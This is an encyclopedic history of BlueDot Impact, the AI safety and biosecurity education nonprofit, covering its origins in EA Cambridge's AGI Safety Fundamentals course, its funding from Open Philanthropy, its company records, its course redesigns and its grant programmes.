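# BlueDot Impact: its origins in EA Cambridge and its history as an organisation

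## From a Cambridge reading group to a separate organisation, 2020 to 2022

BlueDot Impact is a nonprofit that runs free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. It also runs in-person programmes and gives grants to people who want to change career or start a project. According to its *About us* page, it had 20 staff in late 2026, mostly in San Francisco and London, and more than 10,000 people have taken its courses. The organisation dates from August 2022. Before that, its founders ran courses inside Effective Altruism Cambridge, a group at the University of Cambridge. The course they became known for, AGI Safety Fundamentals (AGISF), had its first students in January 2021.

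AI safety is work on preventing serious harm from AI systems. Such harm could come from people misusing the systems, from systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, or from people losing control of them. Much of this work is preparation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks. The field includes technical research, usually called alignment, on making systems do what people want, and governance work on laws, institutions and company policy.

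Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and act on the ways of doing the most good. Its members have worked on global poverty, farm animal welfare and the risk of worldwide catastrophe, and many of them count advanced AI among the largest of those risks. The movement is partly a network of local groups, and the Centre for Effective Altruism's job advertisement *Content Specialist* mentions hundreds that the centre supports. EA Cambridge was one of these. Its *What We Do* describes a student group that runs talks, discussion groups, workshops and research groups. Its legal body, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC (a community interest company, a British form of company for social purposes), ran AGISF.

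### The discussion group and the first curriculum

In November 2020 Dewi Erwan of EA Cambridge spoke to Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, about the state of the field in Cambridge. The city's one regular AI safety activity was a group that met to discuss a paper or blog post its members had read. Erwan thought it worked badly for almost everyone. People could not tell whether they needed to know machine learning, the statistical methods behind modern AI, before they came. Beginners and near-experts attended together because there was no other group. Regulars had large and random gaps in their knowledge, keen newcomers stopped coming, and the best-informed members learned little. The group also did little to move anyone towards a career in the field. Erwan compared the wider situation to a physicist urging people to contribute to quantum physics when no university teaches it.

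Ngo offered to write a curriculum that would take people through the subject in order. The two of them first piloted it with people who could later teach it. Ten leaders of AI safety groups in various countries signed up and formed two cohorts of five, small groups that met regularly to discuss the readings. Ngo and another safety researcher, Evan Hubinger, each led one as its facilitator for seven weeks from January to March 2021. *My Overview of the AI Alignment Landscape*, a long survey of the field, began as the final project of one of Hubinger's participants.

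BlueDot Impact has since told this story more simply. In a later recruitment notice, it wrote that a handful of people at Cambridge wanted to work on AI safety in 2021, found no courses and few people to talk to, and started reading groups that grew into the courses. The 2024 Tech Can't Save Us podcast episode *Courses on AI Safety and Biosecurity with Will Saunter* likewise describes a co-founder turning a university reading group into a course. Erwan's account, from late 2021, is much closer to the events and should count for more. In it, the reading group already existed, and the course was meant to fix its failings. The first students were group leaders from around the world, so AGISF was less local to Cambridge than the simpler story suggests.

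### Summer 2021

Ngo revised the curriculum after the pilot, and applications for a second round opened in late May 2021. Erwan expected about 50 applications, but about five times as many came in. Erwan has given the total as both 268 and 258, without explaining the difference. Lockdowns may have helped, since many people were at home and looking for things to do online.

EA Cambridge accepted 168 participants and found 28 facilitators, most of them outside the UK. Five of the facilitators took two cohorts, which made 33 cohorts of about five people each. Ngo (2021), in *AGI Safety Fundamentals curriculum and application*, gave figures of around 150 participants and 25 facilitators for the same round, and EA Cambridge gave 170 and 30 when it advertised for new facilitators that December. These figures look like roundings.

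The organisers ranked participants and facilitators by their estimate of each person's knowledge of AI safety, skill in machine learning and career stage, so that people in each cohort would have roughly the same background. They then sorted participants into batches of 15, assigned three facilitators of similar rank to each batch, and asked everyone when they were free. Thomas Woodside, who helped with the programme, wrote an algorithm to look for three meeting times that would split each batch into three cohorts. The scheduling website handled time zones badly. It offered people in India only one hour a day, so Erwan had to enter their availability by hand.

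Ngo opened the programme in mid-July with a lecture on machine learning for those who needed it. For the next seven weeks participants did about two hours of reading a week and met their cohort on Zoom for an hour and a half. Five talks by outside speakers and two social events ran alongside. Anyone who wished could then spend about ten hours over four weeks on a capstone project, a piece of research or writing of their own choosing. Cohorts with an interest in governance swapped the last three weeks of technical material for a short governance curriculum. About 120 participants, or 71%, came to at least three quarters of their discussions, a respectable rate for a free online course with no qualification at the end, though some cohorts dwindled to nothing. (Participants' answers to the survey that followed belong with the later figures on graduates.)

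AGISF took most of its format from the introductory "EA fellowship" that EA Cambridge already ran. EA Cambridge advertised the fellowship as a free six-week programme of reading and weekly 90-minute discussions, in groups of three to seven with an experienced facilitator. AGISF kept the small groups and 90-minute discussions, moved them online and used a specialist reading list.

Erwan listed many mistakes, starting with the lack of a proper team. One person had handled too much of the work, which led to many of the other problems. The application form asked vague open questions, which made admissions inconsistent and probably led the course to reject some good applicants who wrote short answers. Participants didn't get details of the capstone project until around week six.

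### The early 2022 round

By October 2021 Ngo had expanded the course to eight weeks of material plus the project, with cohorts of four to six. The first half set out the case for worrying about AGI and the second half turned mostly to proposed technical solutions. Week by week, the subjects were:

- an optional introduction to machine learning, with a lecture and live exercises
- what AGI is and when it might arrive
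- how an AI system could acquire goals at odds with human ones
- how such a system might cause a catastrophe, and what kinds of solution exist
- ways of training AI on human behaviour and human feedback
- ways of splitting a hard task into parts that people can check
- other lines of research, such as interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a neural network
- AI governance
- participants' projects, four weeks later

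Ngo posted the outline publicly and asked for comments. A member of the pilot round objected that the new required readings assumed an AGI would have large-scale goals, whereas the earlier version had shown that this was debatable. Ngo agreed that participants should consider the question and added a reading on it by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

The round ran from January to March 2022 and included a full governance track alongside the alignment track. According to *AI Governance Course*, the post that introduced the governance track, no existing introduction to the field combined breadth, depth and career information in a form that many people could use at once. Organisers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, a university group, wrote the governance curriculum with Ngo.

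EA Cambridge also began to pay facilitators. Erwan expected the number of qualified facilitators to limit the size of the round, and the group offered £800 for roughly four hours a week over eight weeks, or about £25 an hour. Applicants had to know at least half of the readings already, but they didn't need experience of leading discussions. Facilitators could keep the stipend or donate it. Paying as many facilitators as there were the previous summer would have cost £22,400.

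The number of participants is less certain. In December 2021 the organisers said they were on track for more applicants than in the summer. In its current timeline, BlueDot Impact says it launched its "first AI safety course with 400 participants" in 2022. That figure most likely refers to this round, since the first AGISF course the team advertised under the BlueDot name did not start until February 2023. If so, the course BlueDot Impact counts as its first was the third of its kind, and EA Cambridge ran it.

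### Other subjects, and the case for a separate body

The team soon applied the format to alternative proteins. These are substitutes for conventional meat, made from plants, by fermentation or by growing meat from cells, and they interest effective altruists mainly as a way to shrink animal farming. Will Saunter, then in Cambridge, wrote the original curriculum for an Alternative Protein Fundamentals Programme, according to *Welcome to the Fundamentals Program by the Alt Protein Project*, from the EIT Food Alt Protein Project, which later adapted the curriculum for its own members. The programme resembled AGISF. Protein Production Technology's *Alternative Protein Fundamentals Programme*, a notice for the round of 31 January to 27 March 2022, lists eight weeks, two to three hours of reading a week, a 90-minute discussion with a facilitator, and a choice between a technical track and one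 on policy and entrepreneurship. The Good Food Institute, a nonprofit that promotes alternative proteins, helped to develop the programme.

Sources differ on who ran this programme. *EA Virtual Programs*, a forum post of January 2022, says EA Cambridge was organising "another round" of it, which implies at least one earlier run. *EA Updates for January 2022* credits the Cambridge University Alt. Protein Society instead. *The Cambridge Alt Protein Project*, the student project's own entry in a Good Food Institute directory, claims that the project has the largest educational and recruitment programme in the field worldwide. The same few people were probably working under more than one name, as happens in student groups.

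By late 2021 Erwan's team was also developing courses on climate change, biosecurity and nuclear security. This work was an odd fit for a local group. Most AGISF participants lived abroad and had no other tie to Cambridge, while the group's company still had local work to do. Jamie Bernardi, who was by then working on AGISF and posts on the EA Forum as Jamie B, recalled writing a guide for people considering a move to the city when the company was hiring. Erwan was meanwhile wondering whether AGISF should stay selective or grow to a thousand or more people a year. A student group could hardly have run a course of that size without becoming a different kind of organisation. None of the founders made this argument in quite these terms at the time, but it fits the reason they gave.

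### The founders and the spin-out

BlueDot Impact had three co-founders. Erwan had run AGISF from the start, and Hear This Idea's *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (2022) describes him as the previous executive director of EA Cambridge. Saunter had built the alternative protein course, and Cambridge Global Food Security's *Cambridge Alternative Protein Network* lists him as a co-ordinator of the university's research network on the subject.

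After a physics degree at Cambridge, Bernardi spent two years as a machine learning engineer at Audio Analytic, a start-up whose software recognised sounds such as breaking glass. In his spare time he worked with researchers at Oxford on an algorithm that requests human help when it predicts that its next action will do harm, and he left the company on a grant to continue that research. In *Jamie Bernardi*, an article for his old college's magazine, Bernardi (2023) recalls meeting the other two while working independently in Cambridge. Erwan needed someone to take charge of the AI safety course. Bernardi had taken four years to reach the front of the field alone and saw the value of a faster route. He began running the course in 2021, intending to keep up his research, but the course soon left him no time for it. Ngo still named Erwan as the person in charge that October, so Bernardi's role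 probably grew during preparations for the early 2022 round.

Bernardi founded BlueDot Impact in August 2022 with a seed grant from a philanthropic foundation, citing growing demand. Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker close to effective altruism, dates its first support to June of that year. BlueDot Impact registered as a company later.

BlueDot Impact gave a narrower reason in its public announcement on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site. It wrote that the team had created a new organisation "so that we could focus solely on the courses". The two explanations are compatible, because demand made the courses a full-time job that was hard to combine with running a local group. The announcement shows no sign of a quarrel with EA Cambridge or of a change in beliefs. It describes BlueDot Impact as a "non-profit project" that would help people towards careers on pressing problems,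 and its founders as the team mainly responsible for the earlier AGI safety and alternative protein courses.

According to the announcement, the organisers had spent the preceding months working with experts in teaching to make the discussions more engaging, writing down a formal process for designing courses, building systems to help participants meet one another, and collecting opportunities for people to pursue afterwards. They had also put together a team that could run the courses over the long term. Much of this addressed Erwan's own complaints about the summer of 2021, especially the lack of a team.

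The announcement must have appeared between September and early December 2022. In the comments, Erwan mentions talks held in "August and September of this year", and the team's next call for applicants links back to the post. The EA Forum (2022) dates that call to 13 December, and its list of posts from the afternoon of 9 December onwards does not include the announcement, so it was already up by then. Another Cambridge project, ERA, also announced on 13 December that it was splitting off from its parent group, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative.

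In an episode of the podcast Hear This Idea released on 30 November, Erwan discussed setting up the organisation, turning pilot programmes into large ones, the skills the EA community lacked, and the need for more strategic goals. AI was one of several subjects when BlueDot Impact introduced itself. The episode's notes list courses on AGI and alternative proteins, with one on global catastrophic biological risks "coming soon".

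Very little changed for people applying to AGISF. BlueDot Impact told them in the December call that the project had "spun out of Cambridge Effective Altruism" and that the same team would run the course. The course kept Ngo's curriculum, the eight weeks of discussion and the four-week project.

### The dispute over the name

The first question under the announcement was why the founders had chosen the name when another biosecurity project was already called BlueDot. Erwan replied that the team did not expect significant problems. He said they had talked to the other BlueDot in August and September and taken advice from people inside and outside biosecurity. They always used the full name "BlueDot Impact", their branding looked very different, and the public mostly saw the websites of individual courses. He added that people they surveyed had overwhelmingly preferred the name.

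Erwan added that the search for a name had begun in summer 2021, during the second round of AGISF and a full year before the founding, so at least the idea of a separate brand predates 2022.

A second commenter asked whether the other BlueDot had been happy with the choice, or whether the founders had heard its objections and decided the trade-off was worth it. Nobody in the thread answered. Another commenter, who had both organisations in their biosecurity network, was "a little annoyed". The overlap was going to grow because a biosecurity course was on the way. BlueDot Impact kept the name.

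## Grants and company records

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, made its first grant to BlueDot Impact in June 2022 and four more by mid-2025. These five grants provided nearly all of BlueDot's funding for most of its history.

### Five grants from one funder

Some of the figures come from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds projects on Open Philanthropy's recommendation and publishes a list of them. Open Philanthropy published others. All five grants were for general support, so BlueDot could spend the money on whatever it needed. Open Philanthropy's reason for giving seems to have narrowed over time. The 2022 grant came under the heading "Effective Altruism", and those of 2024 and 2025 came under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", which means bringing more people into preventing worldwide disasters.

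Open Philanthropy first listed the August 2024 grant as £3,867,018, or about $4,977,548, over two years. A later version of its record, copied in Longterm Wiki's *BlueDot Impact — General Support (2024)*, lists $2,468,511 over the same two years, with a note that the amount changed in February 2025 but no reason for the change. BlueDot still counts $5M as raised in 2024.

| Date | Amount | Period | Source |
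|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | $2,009,000 | not given | Good Ventures |
| June 2023 | £300,000 (about $388,890) | not given | Open Philanthropy |
| July 2023 | £1,220,321 (about $1,542,364) | not given | Good Ventures |
| August 2024 | £3,867,018 (about $4,977,548), later $2,468,511 | two years | Open Philanthropy; Longterm Wiki |
| June 2025 | $25,649,888 | three years | Good Ventures |

The five grants total about $34.6M with the original 2024 figure and about $32.1M with the revised one. The last grant was nearly three times the size of the first four combined, even at their original amounts. Spread evenly over its term, it would give BlueDot about $8.5M a year, compared with $2.5M a year from the 2024 grant as first announced.

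Before its headquarters moved to San Francisco in 2026, BlueDot Impact said it had raised $35M since 2022. Open Philanthropy's grants make up 92% to 99% of that, depending on the 2024 figure used. If BlueDot counted the 2024 grant in full, all its other donors together had given less than $1M.

### The 2024 appeal

BlueDot did try to find other donors. In mid-2024 BlueDot Impact published an appeal for $5M towards its budget for 2024 to 2026. It argued that governments struggle to attract and train capable staff, while technology companies have reasons to move fast and cut corners, so someone else had to teach the people making decisions in both. It asked for gifts of three sizes:

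- one of more than $2M, to expand its operations, improve the courses for every student and prepare for 2025
- two or three of $700,000 to $1M, each of which would support one course for a year
- three to five of $200,000 to $400,000, each of which would pay for one round of a course, with 400 students

BlueDot wanted to hire more full-time facilitators, whom it called Teaching Fellows, and to write its own teaching material instead of relying on existing readings. In 2025 it hoped to design five to ten new courses. It also planned to open its software to the roughly 100 student groups that ran their own versions of its courses, often from old copies of the curriculum.

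The appeal aimed to bring in six to nine donors. Instead, Open Philanthropy's grant that August covered almost exactly the sum BlueDot had asked for, over about the same period. Smaller gifts may have come in as well, but the totals above suggest they added little.

### The later money

By late 2026 BlueDot Impact was reporting $71M raised, up from an earlier total of $35M. It doesn't name the donors. Its timeline lists $5M raised in 2024 and $25M in 2025 but no fundraising under 2026, although the extra money must have come in after BlueDot published the $35M figure. No public record of a 2026 grant to BlueDot has been found.

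This makes it hard to say how much BlueDot depends on Coefficient Giving today. If the new money came entirely from other donors, the five known grants would be 45% to 49% of everything BlueDot has raised. If Coefficient Giving gave it, its share would still be above 90%.

The $71M is also a poor measure of what BlueDot spends on itself. The 2025 grant runs until about mid-2028, so BlueDot may not yet have received all of it. BlueDot also passes some of the money on to other people, having awarded $12.6M in grants of its own.

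### Who held the money before BlueDot had a company

According to Companies House's *Filing history for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)*, EA Cambridge's company, Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC, was incorporated on 30 September 2021, after EA Cambridge had run the first two rounds of AGISF. The company changed its name to Meridian Impact CIC on 8 May 2024. It is registered separately from BlueDot.

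When BlueDot started in August 2022, it had no company of its own. It became a project of Effective Ventures, a British charity formerly called the Centre for Effective Altruism, through fiscal sponsorship. In this arrangement, the charity provides the legal entity, receives donations for the project and is responsible for how the project spends them, while the project's own director runs it day to day. Effective Ventures also sponsored better-known effective altruist organisations, including the careers advice service 80,000 Hours.

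Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2023) places BlueDot's arrival under "FY22", the year to June 2022. That is probably a slip, because the charity's accounts for that year include no BlueDot fund. The fund first appears in the following year, and Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements* (2024) carries it forward:

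| Year to 30 June | Income | Spending | Balance at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | £499,682 | £417,233 | £82,449 |
| 2024 | £481,481 | £539,487 | £24,443 |

These sums are much smaller than the grants. The first year's income was worth about $630,000 at the exchange rate Open Philanthropy used in July 2023, less than a third of the 2022 grant alone. Payment in instalments would not easily explain the gap, since Effective Ventures normally counts a grant as income once it is entitled to the money. The charity therefore held only part of BlueDot's funds, and it is unclear who held the rest. It could have been the Cambridge company or a sister charity in the United States that sponsored some projects jointly with Effective Ventures, but neither set of accounts links BlueDot's money to either body.

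An entry in the accounts records that Effective Ventures made a £500,000 grant to Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC in April 2022, and that the company repaid it in the year to June 2023. The terms required repayment because the company had "secured other funding". That funding may have been Open Philanthropy's grant of June 2022, which would fit the timing. However, the entry names neither the new funder nor BlueDot, and EA Cambridge could have been raising money for its other work.

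### The company and its American counterpart

BlueDot Impact Ltd was incorporated on 27 June 2023, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)*. It is a company limited by guarantee, a common form for British nonprofits. Such a company has no shareholders, and its members promise to contribute a fixed sum if it fails.

BlueDot stayed with Effective Ventures for another eight months. In November 2023 the charity's trustees decided to turn all their projects into independent organisations and eventually close the charity. BlueDot had registered its company five months earlier, so it was probably already preparing to leave. It completed its separation from the charity on 29 February 2024, 18 months after separating from EA Cambridge. This was four weeks after the philanthropic adviser Longview left and well before most of the larger projects did.

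The new company's first accounts, for the period to 30 June 2024, were due by 27 March 2025. Those accounts and later ones should cover its spending after it left Effective Ventures. The charity's reports cover only the earlier period.

The company's charitable status is less clear than its legal form. BlueDot Impact's *Privacy Policy* (2026), in force from 15 October 2026, calls it "a UK non-profit" and gives a company number but no charity number. A British nonprofit company is not automatically a charity, and a registered charity would normally give its number. The omission suggests, but doesn't prove, that BlueDot Impact Ltd isn't a registered charity.

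BlueDot also has an American body. Gudsy's *Bluedot Impact Us Inc*, an entry in a directory of nonprofits, places it in Collingswood, New Jersey, and dates its 501(c)(3) status, the usual tax status of an American charity, to September 2024. BlueDot could therefore take tax-deductible American donations well before it moved its headquarters to San Francisco. Open Philanthropy's grant records name only "BlueDot Impact", so they don't show which of the two bodies received the 2025 money.

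### Assessing applications for its own funder

In 2026 BlueDot also began helping its funder, Coefficient Giving, choose whom to support through a programme for individuals who want careers in reducing global catastrophic risks. The programme pays for things such as graduate study, unpaid internships, or a few months of independent study between jobs. In a notice dated May 2026 and added to *Career development and transition funding*, Coefficient Giving announced that it would evaluate applications jointly with BlueDot "for the next several weeks", though it kept the final decision on every application. BlueDot was by then running similar grants of its own.

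The programme could already share applications with outside advisers, but BlueDot's position was unusual because it depended on Coefficient Giving's money while advising it on other people's requests. Some applicants were also likely to be former BlueDot students. One past recipient, Alexandra Souly, was a software engineer at Microsoft who took a BlueDot course and then received a grant that helped to pay for a master's degree in machine learning. She later joined the UK AI Security Institute. Coefficient Giving kept the final decision, which limits the conflict of interest, but it is unclear from the notice how the two organisations divided the work or whether BlueDot recused itself from applications by its own alumni.

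### For and against a single large funder

Effective Ventures also received most of its money from Open Philanthropy while BlueDot was one of its projects. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK) listed this reliance among its main risks but seemed fairly relaxed about it. Its staff worked closely with several of the funder's grantmakers, and it expected "ample warning" if Open Philanthropy decided to stop supporting a project, leaving time to scale down. BlueDot's 2024 appeal contains another argument for large gifts. The biggest donation would have let the whole organisation grow, while each of the smaller ones would have paid for a single course or round.

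The strongest evidence on the other side also comes from Effective Ventures. Another of its major donors, the FTX Foundation, filed for bankruptcy in November 2022 along with the cryptocurrency exchange behind it. Effective Ventures lost all future grants from the foundation and paid £3,340,021 to settle with the bankruptcy estate. One of its projects, an educational programme for young people called Project Solve, had no other funding and closed. Other projects survived by finding new donors or cutting their plans. In response, Effective Ventures tightened its financial controls so that each project would have enough money to wind down in an orderly way if its funding stopped.

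The Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker housed at Effective Ventures, wanted to rely less on Open Philanthropy, even though it was far less dependent than BlueDot. The fund's *April 2023* (2023) puts Open Philanthropy's share of the fund's 2022 funding at about 45% and describes its efforts to become more independent. Open Philanthropy helped by offering, for six months, to add two dollars for every dollar that small donors gave, up to $3.5M.

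Advance warning protects an organisation if a funder changes its mind, but not if the funder collapses overnight, as FTX did. Nothing suggests that Coefficient Giving is at risk of that, and a three-year grant gives BlueDot more time to plan than most nonprofits have. The revision of the 2024 grant shows that a funder can change an award partway through, but it is weak evidence of any loss of confidence in BlueDot, because a grant ten times the revised amount followed four months later. The larger concern is how much BlueDot would now have to wind down if it lost its funding. It plans to grow from 20 staff to 50 within a year, and with a payroll of that size it would need much larger reserves to meet the standard that Effective Ventures set for its projects.

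## Courses, staff and mission in BlueDot's own words

BlueDot Impact began in 2022 with two courses, one on AGI safety and one on alternative proteins. By late 2026 it had four main courses, none of them about food. It had also added grants, an incubator and a fellowship since autumn 2025.

### Courses from 2022 to 2024

BlueDot Impact had probably dropped its Alternative Protein Fundamentals course by the end of 2023, and may never have run a round of it after leaving EA Cambridge. A photograph in an article Bernardi wrote in autumn 2023 shows him and Saunter on a plane to San Francisco to meet leaders in alternative proteins and AI. But BlueDot Impact left alternative proteins out of its report on 2023 and its plans for 2024. In a 2025 post, it mentioned the course only as a name its earliest followers might know.

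BlueDot doesn't seem to have published a reason. Its funding may explain this, since Open Philanthropy made its June 2023 grant as part of its work on global catastrophic risks, where meat substitutes have no obvious place. Saunter also moved to another subject, and by 2024 Tech Can't Save Us was introducing him as BlueDot's biosecurity lead. The EIT Food Alt Protein Project had adapted his curriculum, and an NGO that grew out of that project now offers a ten-week programme, according to the Good Food Institute's directory entry *Alternative Proteins Fundamentals Programme (APFP)*.

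In 2023 BlueDot redesigned the alignment course, wrote a new one on AI governance and piloted one on pandemics with 100 professionals from medicine, public health and synthetic biology. EA Cambridge had already run a governance track in early 2022, so the subject was less new to the organisation than BlueDot's timeline suggests.

BlueDot also automated much of its administration that year. In January its course was a static web page, staff had no reliable record of who did the reading or came to discussions, and moving one student to another cohort took five to ten minutes. By December students ticked off readings in BlueDot's own software, a video system recorded attendance, and students could change cohort without help. BlueDot said it could now launch a course every month instead of every four or five months, with no more staff than before.

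BlueDot Impact dropped the name "AGI Safety Fundamentals" in the same year. It still used the name for the course that ran from February to April 2023, but by autumn Bernardi was writing "AI Safety Fundamentals", even when referring to the 2021 courses. The new name may have been easier to explain to the wider public that had discovered the subject through ChatGPT.

It lasted about two years. In 2025 BlueDot merged its AI Safety Fundamentals and Biosecurity Fundamentals websites into one under its own name, saying that many students took courses in both subjects and that staff had to copy every change from site to site. In the dispute over the BlueDot name, one of the safeguards Erwan had offered was that the public mostly saw the names of the courses, and the merger undid it. In 2026 BlueDot Impact was telling readers that it was neither the Canadian disease-tracking company BlueDot nor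 a note-taking app also called BlueDot. Its network of former students, the "AI Safety Fundamentals Community", still uses the older brand.

The format changed more slowly than the names. In mid-2024 BlueDot Impact described a course with eight weeks of reading, exercises and weekly meetings, followed by four weeks on a project. A facilitator led six to nine students through role-plays, case studies and debates, and the best projects won cash prizes. The course took about five hours a week, or some 60 hours in total. Apart from the exercises and prizes, it was close to the course Erwan and Ngo had run in summer 2021.

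### The 2025 rebuild

BlueDot began shortening its courses before it replaced them. Luke Drago, a former student who took over the governance course, cut it from 12 weeks to five, according to BlueDot Impact's July 2025 job advertisement for a *(Senior) AI Governance Specialist*. BlueDot also ran a five-day course, *Intro to Transformative AI*, in 2025.

The larger change followed OpenAI's announcement in December 2024 of o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. BlueDot concluded from o3's results in coding and mathematics that AI was advancing faster than its courses allowed for. It then interviewed more than 50 experts about how soon AI might pose major risks, how much it would cost to control, and whether it would help attackers more than defenders. Those who feared bad actors most leaned towards central government control over the training and use of AI, while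 those who feared concentrated power preferred decentralised development and a society better able to absorb shocks.

BlueDot's answer was to teach all of it. It adopted "defence in depth", the principle behind nuclear reactors and aircraft, in which several independent safeguards stand between a fault and a disaster. It sorted work on AI safety into five layers:

- preventing rogue or hostile groups from training dangerous models, for example through treaties and controls on computing power
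- detecting what a model can do before it causes harm
- constraining models that have dangerous abilities
- withstanding attacks that get through, with better biosecurity and cybersecurity
- adapting the economy and public institutions to AGI

The principle works only if the layers fail independently. BlueDot noted that detection and constraint both depend on technical safety research, so a mistake in that research could weaken two layers at once. It also expected fierce disagreement over what counts as "dangerous" in each layer.

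The plan had three levels: a two-hour introduction called The Future of AI, four foundational courses, and advanced courses for specialists. AGI Strategy was the first foundational course to launch, in about September 2025, followed by Technical AI Safety and a governance course. The fourth planned course, Defensive Engineering, is not on the late 2026 list, which has Biosecurity instead. The closest offering to an advanced course is a project course for people who have finished Technical AI Safety.

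BlueDot lowered its target for the introductory course before the rebuild was complete. In spring 2025 it told job applicants that it planned to bring AI safety education to "millions" that year. By July the target was about 100,000 people a year by 2027.

### How a course runs now

These were the courses on offer in 2026:

| Course | Length | Intended for |
|---|---|---|
| AGI Strategy | 25 hours | anyone; BlueDot recommends starting here |
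| Frontier AI Governance | 25 hours | people in policy or moving into it |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 hours | researchers and engineers who know how language models are trained |
| Biosecurity | 30 hours | scientists, engineers, founders and policy staff, with or without biology |
| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 30 hours | people who can code |
| The Future of AI | 2 hours, alone | complete beginners |

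In November, BlueDot Impact listed its four main courses at 25 to 40 hours and advertised a 90-minute course for beginners. These lengths may have changed slightly since then.

Students on the main courses can study intensively, for five hours a day, or part-time, for five hours a week. BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy* has five units, so it takes five days or five weeks, while *Biosecurity* takes six days or six weeks. For each unit, students spend two to three hours reading and writing, then join about eight others on Zoom for two hours with a facilitator who works in the field. The intensive version is a change from BlueDot's position in its report on 2023, where it defended part-time courses on the ground that the most skilled people would already have demanding jobs.

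The biggest change since 2024 is that the project is now a separate course. A student can finish in less than half the time, but one who takes AGI Strategy, Technical AI Safety and the Project Sprint will spend 85 hours, well over the old total. According to BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, staff also look for promising people during the course, introduce them to hiring managers and offer grants to those who finish with something to build.

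### Incubators, a startup studio and grants

BlueDot launched its AGI Strategy course alongside a $1M fund for new projects. By late 2025, the course had attracted 15 founders who had each previously raised at least $1M, and BlueDot had awarded $130,000 to a "risk engine" for AI insurance and to cybersecurity for critical infrastructure.

BlueDot Impact invited some of the students to an "incubator week". Seven people came to the London office for the first one, in about October 2025, expecting an in-person version of the course. On the first day the organisers decided to run something closer to an incubator and aimed to find at least one pair of co-founders. BlueDot Impact wrote that it saw that day that none of the seven would start anything together. They wrote six plans, on subjects such as data centre security, but there was no final pitch day, and people who had signed up for a course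 felt some "whiplash". One start-up, Exona, which works on pricing the risks of AI models, still came out of the week with a £50,000 grant. A month later, BlueDot Impact reported that the company had raised more money and was hiring.

Two more weeks followed before Christmas, with a day for pitches. In spring 2026 the Effective Altruism website listed the terms as $5,000 on the spot for a strong pitch and up to $45,000 after two weeks of progress, with a path to $200,000 for the strongest teams. By late 2026 BlueDot was offering up to $200,000 within two weeks. It had also stopped trying to match strangers, and asked applicants to bring a friend or colleague instead. BlueDot Impact's *Incubator Week* lists 50 past participants and more than $10M in outside funding. It doesn't list how many organisations raised that money, so it is hard to tell whether many of them succeeded or one or two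 did very well.

BlueDot's "startup studio" reversed the method. Staff would choose a problem and study it in depth, then recruit an experienced founder to solve it. For the first trial, in late 2025, BlueDot worked with Jonah Weinbaum and Hugo Walrand on stockpiles of protective equipment for pandemics. The team did more than 50 interviews in three weeks.

BlueDot based its case for stockpiling respirators on a scenario in which someone releases ten pathogens, each about as contagious as COVID-19, with a 20% fatality rate. Governments order a lockdown, which holds only while people have food, water and power at home. The workers who supply these will stay away if they expect to infect their families, so they need effective masks. BlueDot said the United States had enough N95 masks to cover its health workers for 10 to 20 days, and no stockpile for critical workers in other industries. It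 wanted reusable rubber-type respirators, whose filters last six to twelve months, and estimated that stockpiles for North America could cost from $1 billion to $20 billion. It knew of fewer than ten people working on the problem full time. BlueDot gave no probability for this extreme scenario, but its argument about essential workers would also apply to a milder pandemic.

A year later, BlueDot Impact's *Programs* lists neither the studio nor a scheme to host 10 to 20 entrepreneurs at a time from mid-2026. BlueDot Impact's *Head of Operations*, a job advertisement from about the turn of the year, had described the scheme as part of the next phase. *Programs* does list Incubator Week, a bootcamp in AI security, and the Deep Field Fellowship, which is eight full-time weeks in San Francisco for people new to the field or familiar with only one part of it. BlueDot pays for flights, housing and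 food, and the next round starts in February 2027.

Grants grew much faster. BlueDot Impact's *Grants* gives the following totals for late 2026, from which the averages follow:

| Grant | Size | Awarded | Number | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid | up to $20,000 | $4.3M | 1,359 | about $3,200 |
| Career Transition | $20,000–$200,000 | $5.3M | 84 | about $63,000 |
| Media | $20,000–$200,000 | $803,000 | 11 | $73,000 |
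| Seed | $20,000–$200,000 | $1.5M | 19 | about $79,000 |

These add up to about $11.9M, while BlueDot Impact reports $12.6M on its *About us* page. The difference might be awards made before the four types existed. Nearly all of the money dates from 2026, since one of the first posts in BlueDot Impact's *Sitemap* (2026) announces only $50,000 in rapid grants so far. Applicants don't need to have taken a course, so BlueDot now also acts as a grantmaker for the wider field.

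### Staff and offices

Of the three co-founders, Erwan has remained chief executive. Bernardi was BlueDot's AI safety lead in autumn 2023, keeping the course up to date and helping to teach British officials who were working on AI regulation. He spent the winter of 2024 as a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and then became a fellow at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), where his profile says that he "previously ran" the course. IAPS later reported that he planned to look for a role in British AI policy, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, later described him as an independent policy researcher. None of these sources gives a reason for the move. BlueDot's staff list for late 2026 includes a co-founder, probably Saunter, as well as a chief executive.

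BlueDot paid other people to lead most discussions. It began hiring its first Teaching Fellows for 2024, on short contracts, to facilitate five to ten cohorts each. Drago recruited 20 to 30 facilitators for the governance course alone.

The permanent team was much smaller. BlueDot had five full-time staff in July 2025 and still described itself as a team of five late that year. Around the turn of 2026 it said it had grown from four people to eight in four months. It has not explained why the team was so small, but several things could explain it. Automation and contract facilitators let it run more courses without hiring, and people had left. Besides Bernardi, Drago had left and co-founded a company, Workshop Labs, and Adam Jones, who led the alignment course, had joined Anthropic. BlueDot presented Drago's and Jones's moves as a selling point when it advertised for their successors. The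 three-year grant of June 2025 then paid for growth, but new staff took months to arrive. Open Philanthropy's cut to the 2024 grant might also have held back hiring, or the funder might have cut it because a small team was spending less than planned.

The podcast episode *Growing BlueDot's Impact w/ Li-Lian Ang* (Into AI Safety, 2025) introduces Ang as BlueDot's first hire and its product manager, which suggests that the founders did much of the early work themselves. By November 2026 BlueDot had 20 staff and planned to have 50 a year later.

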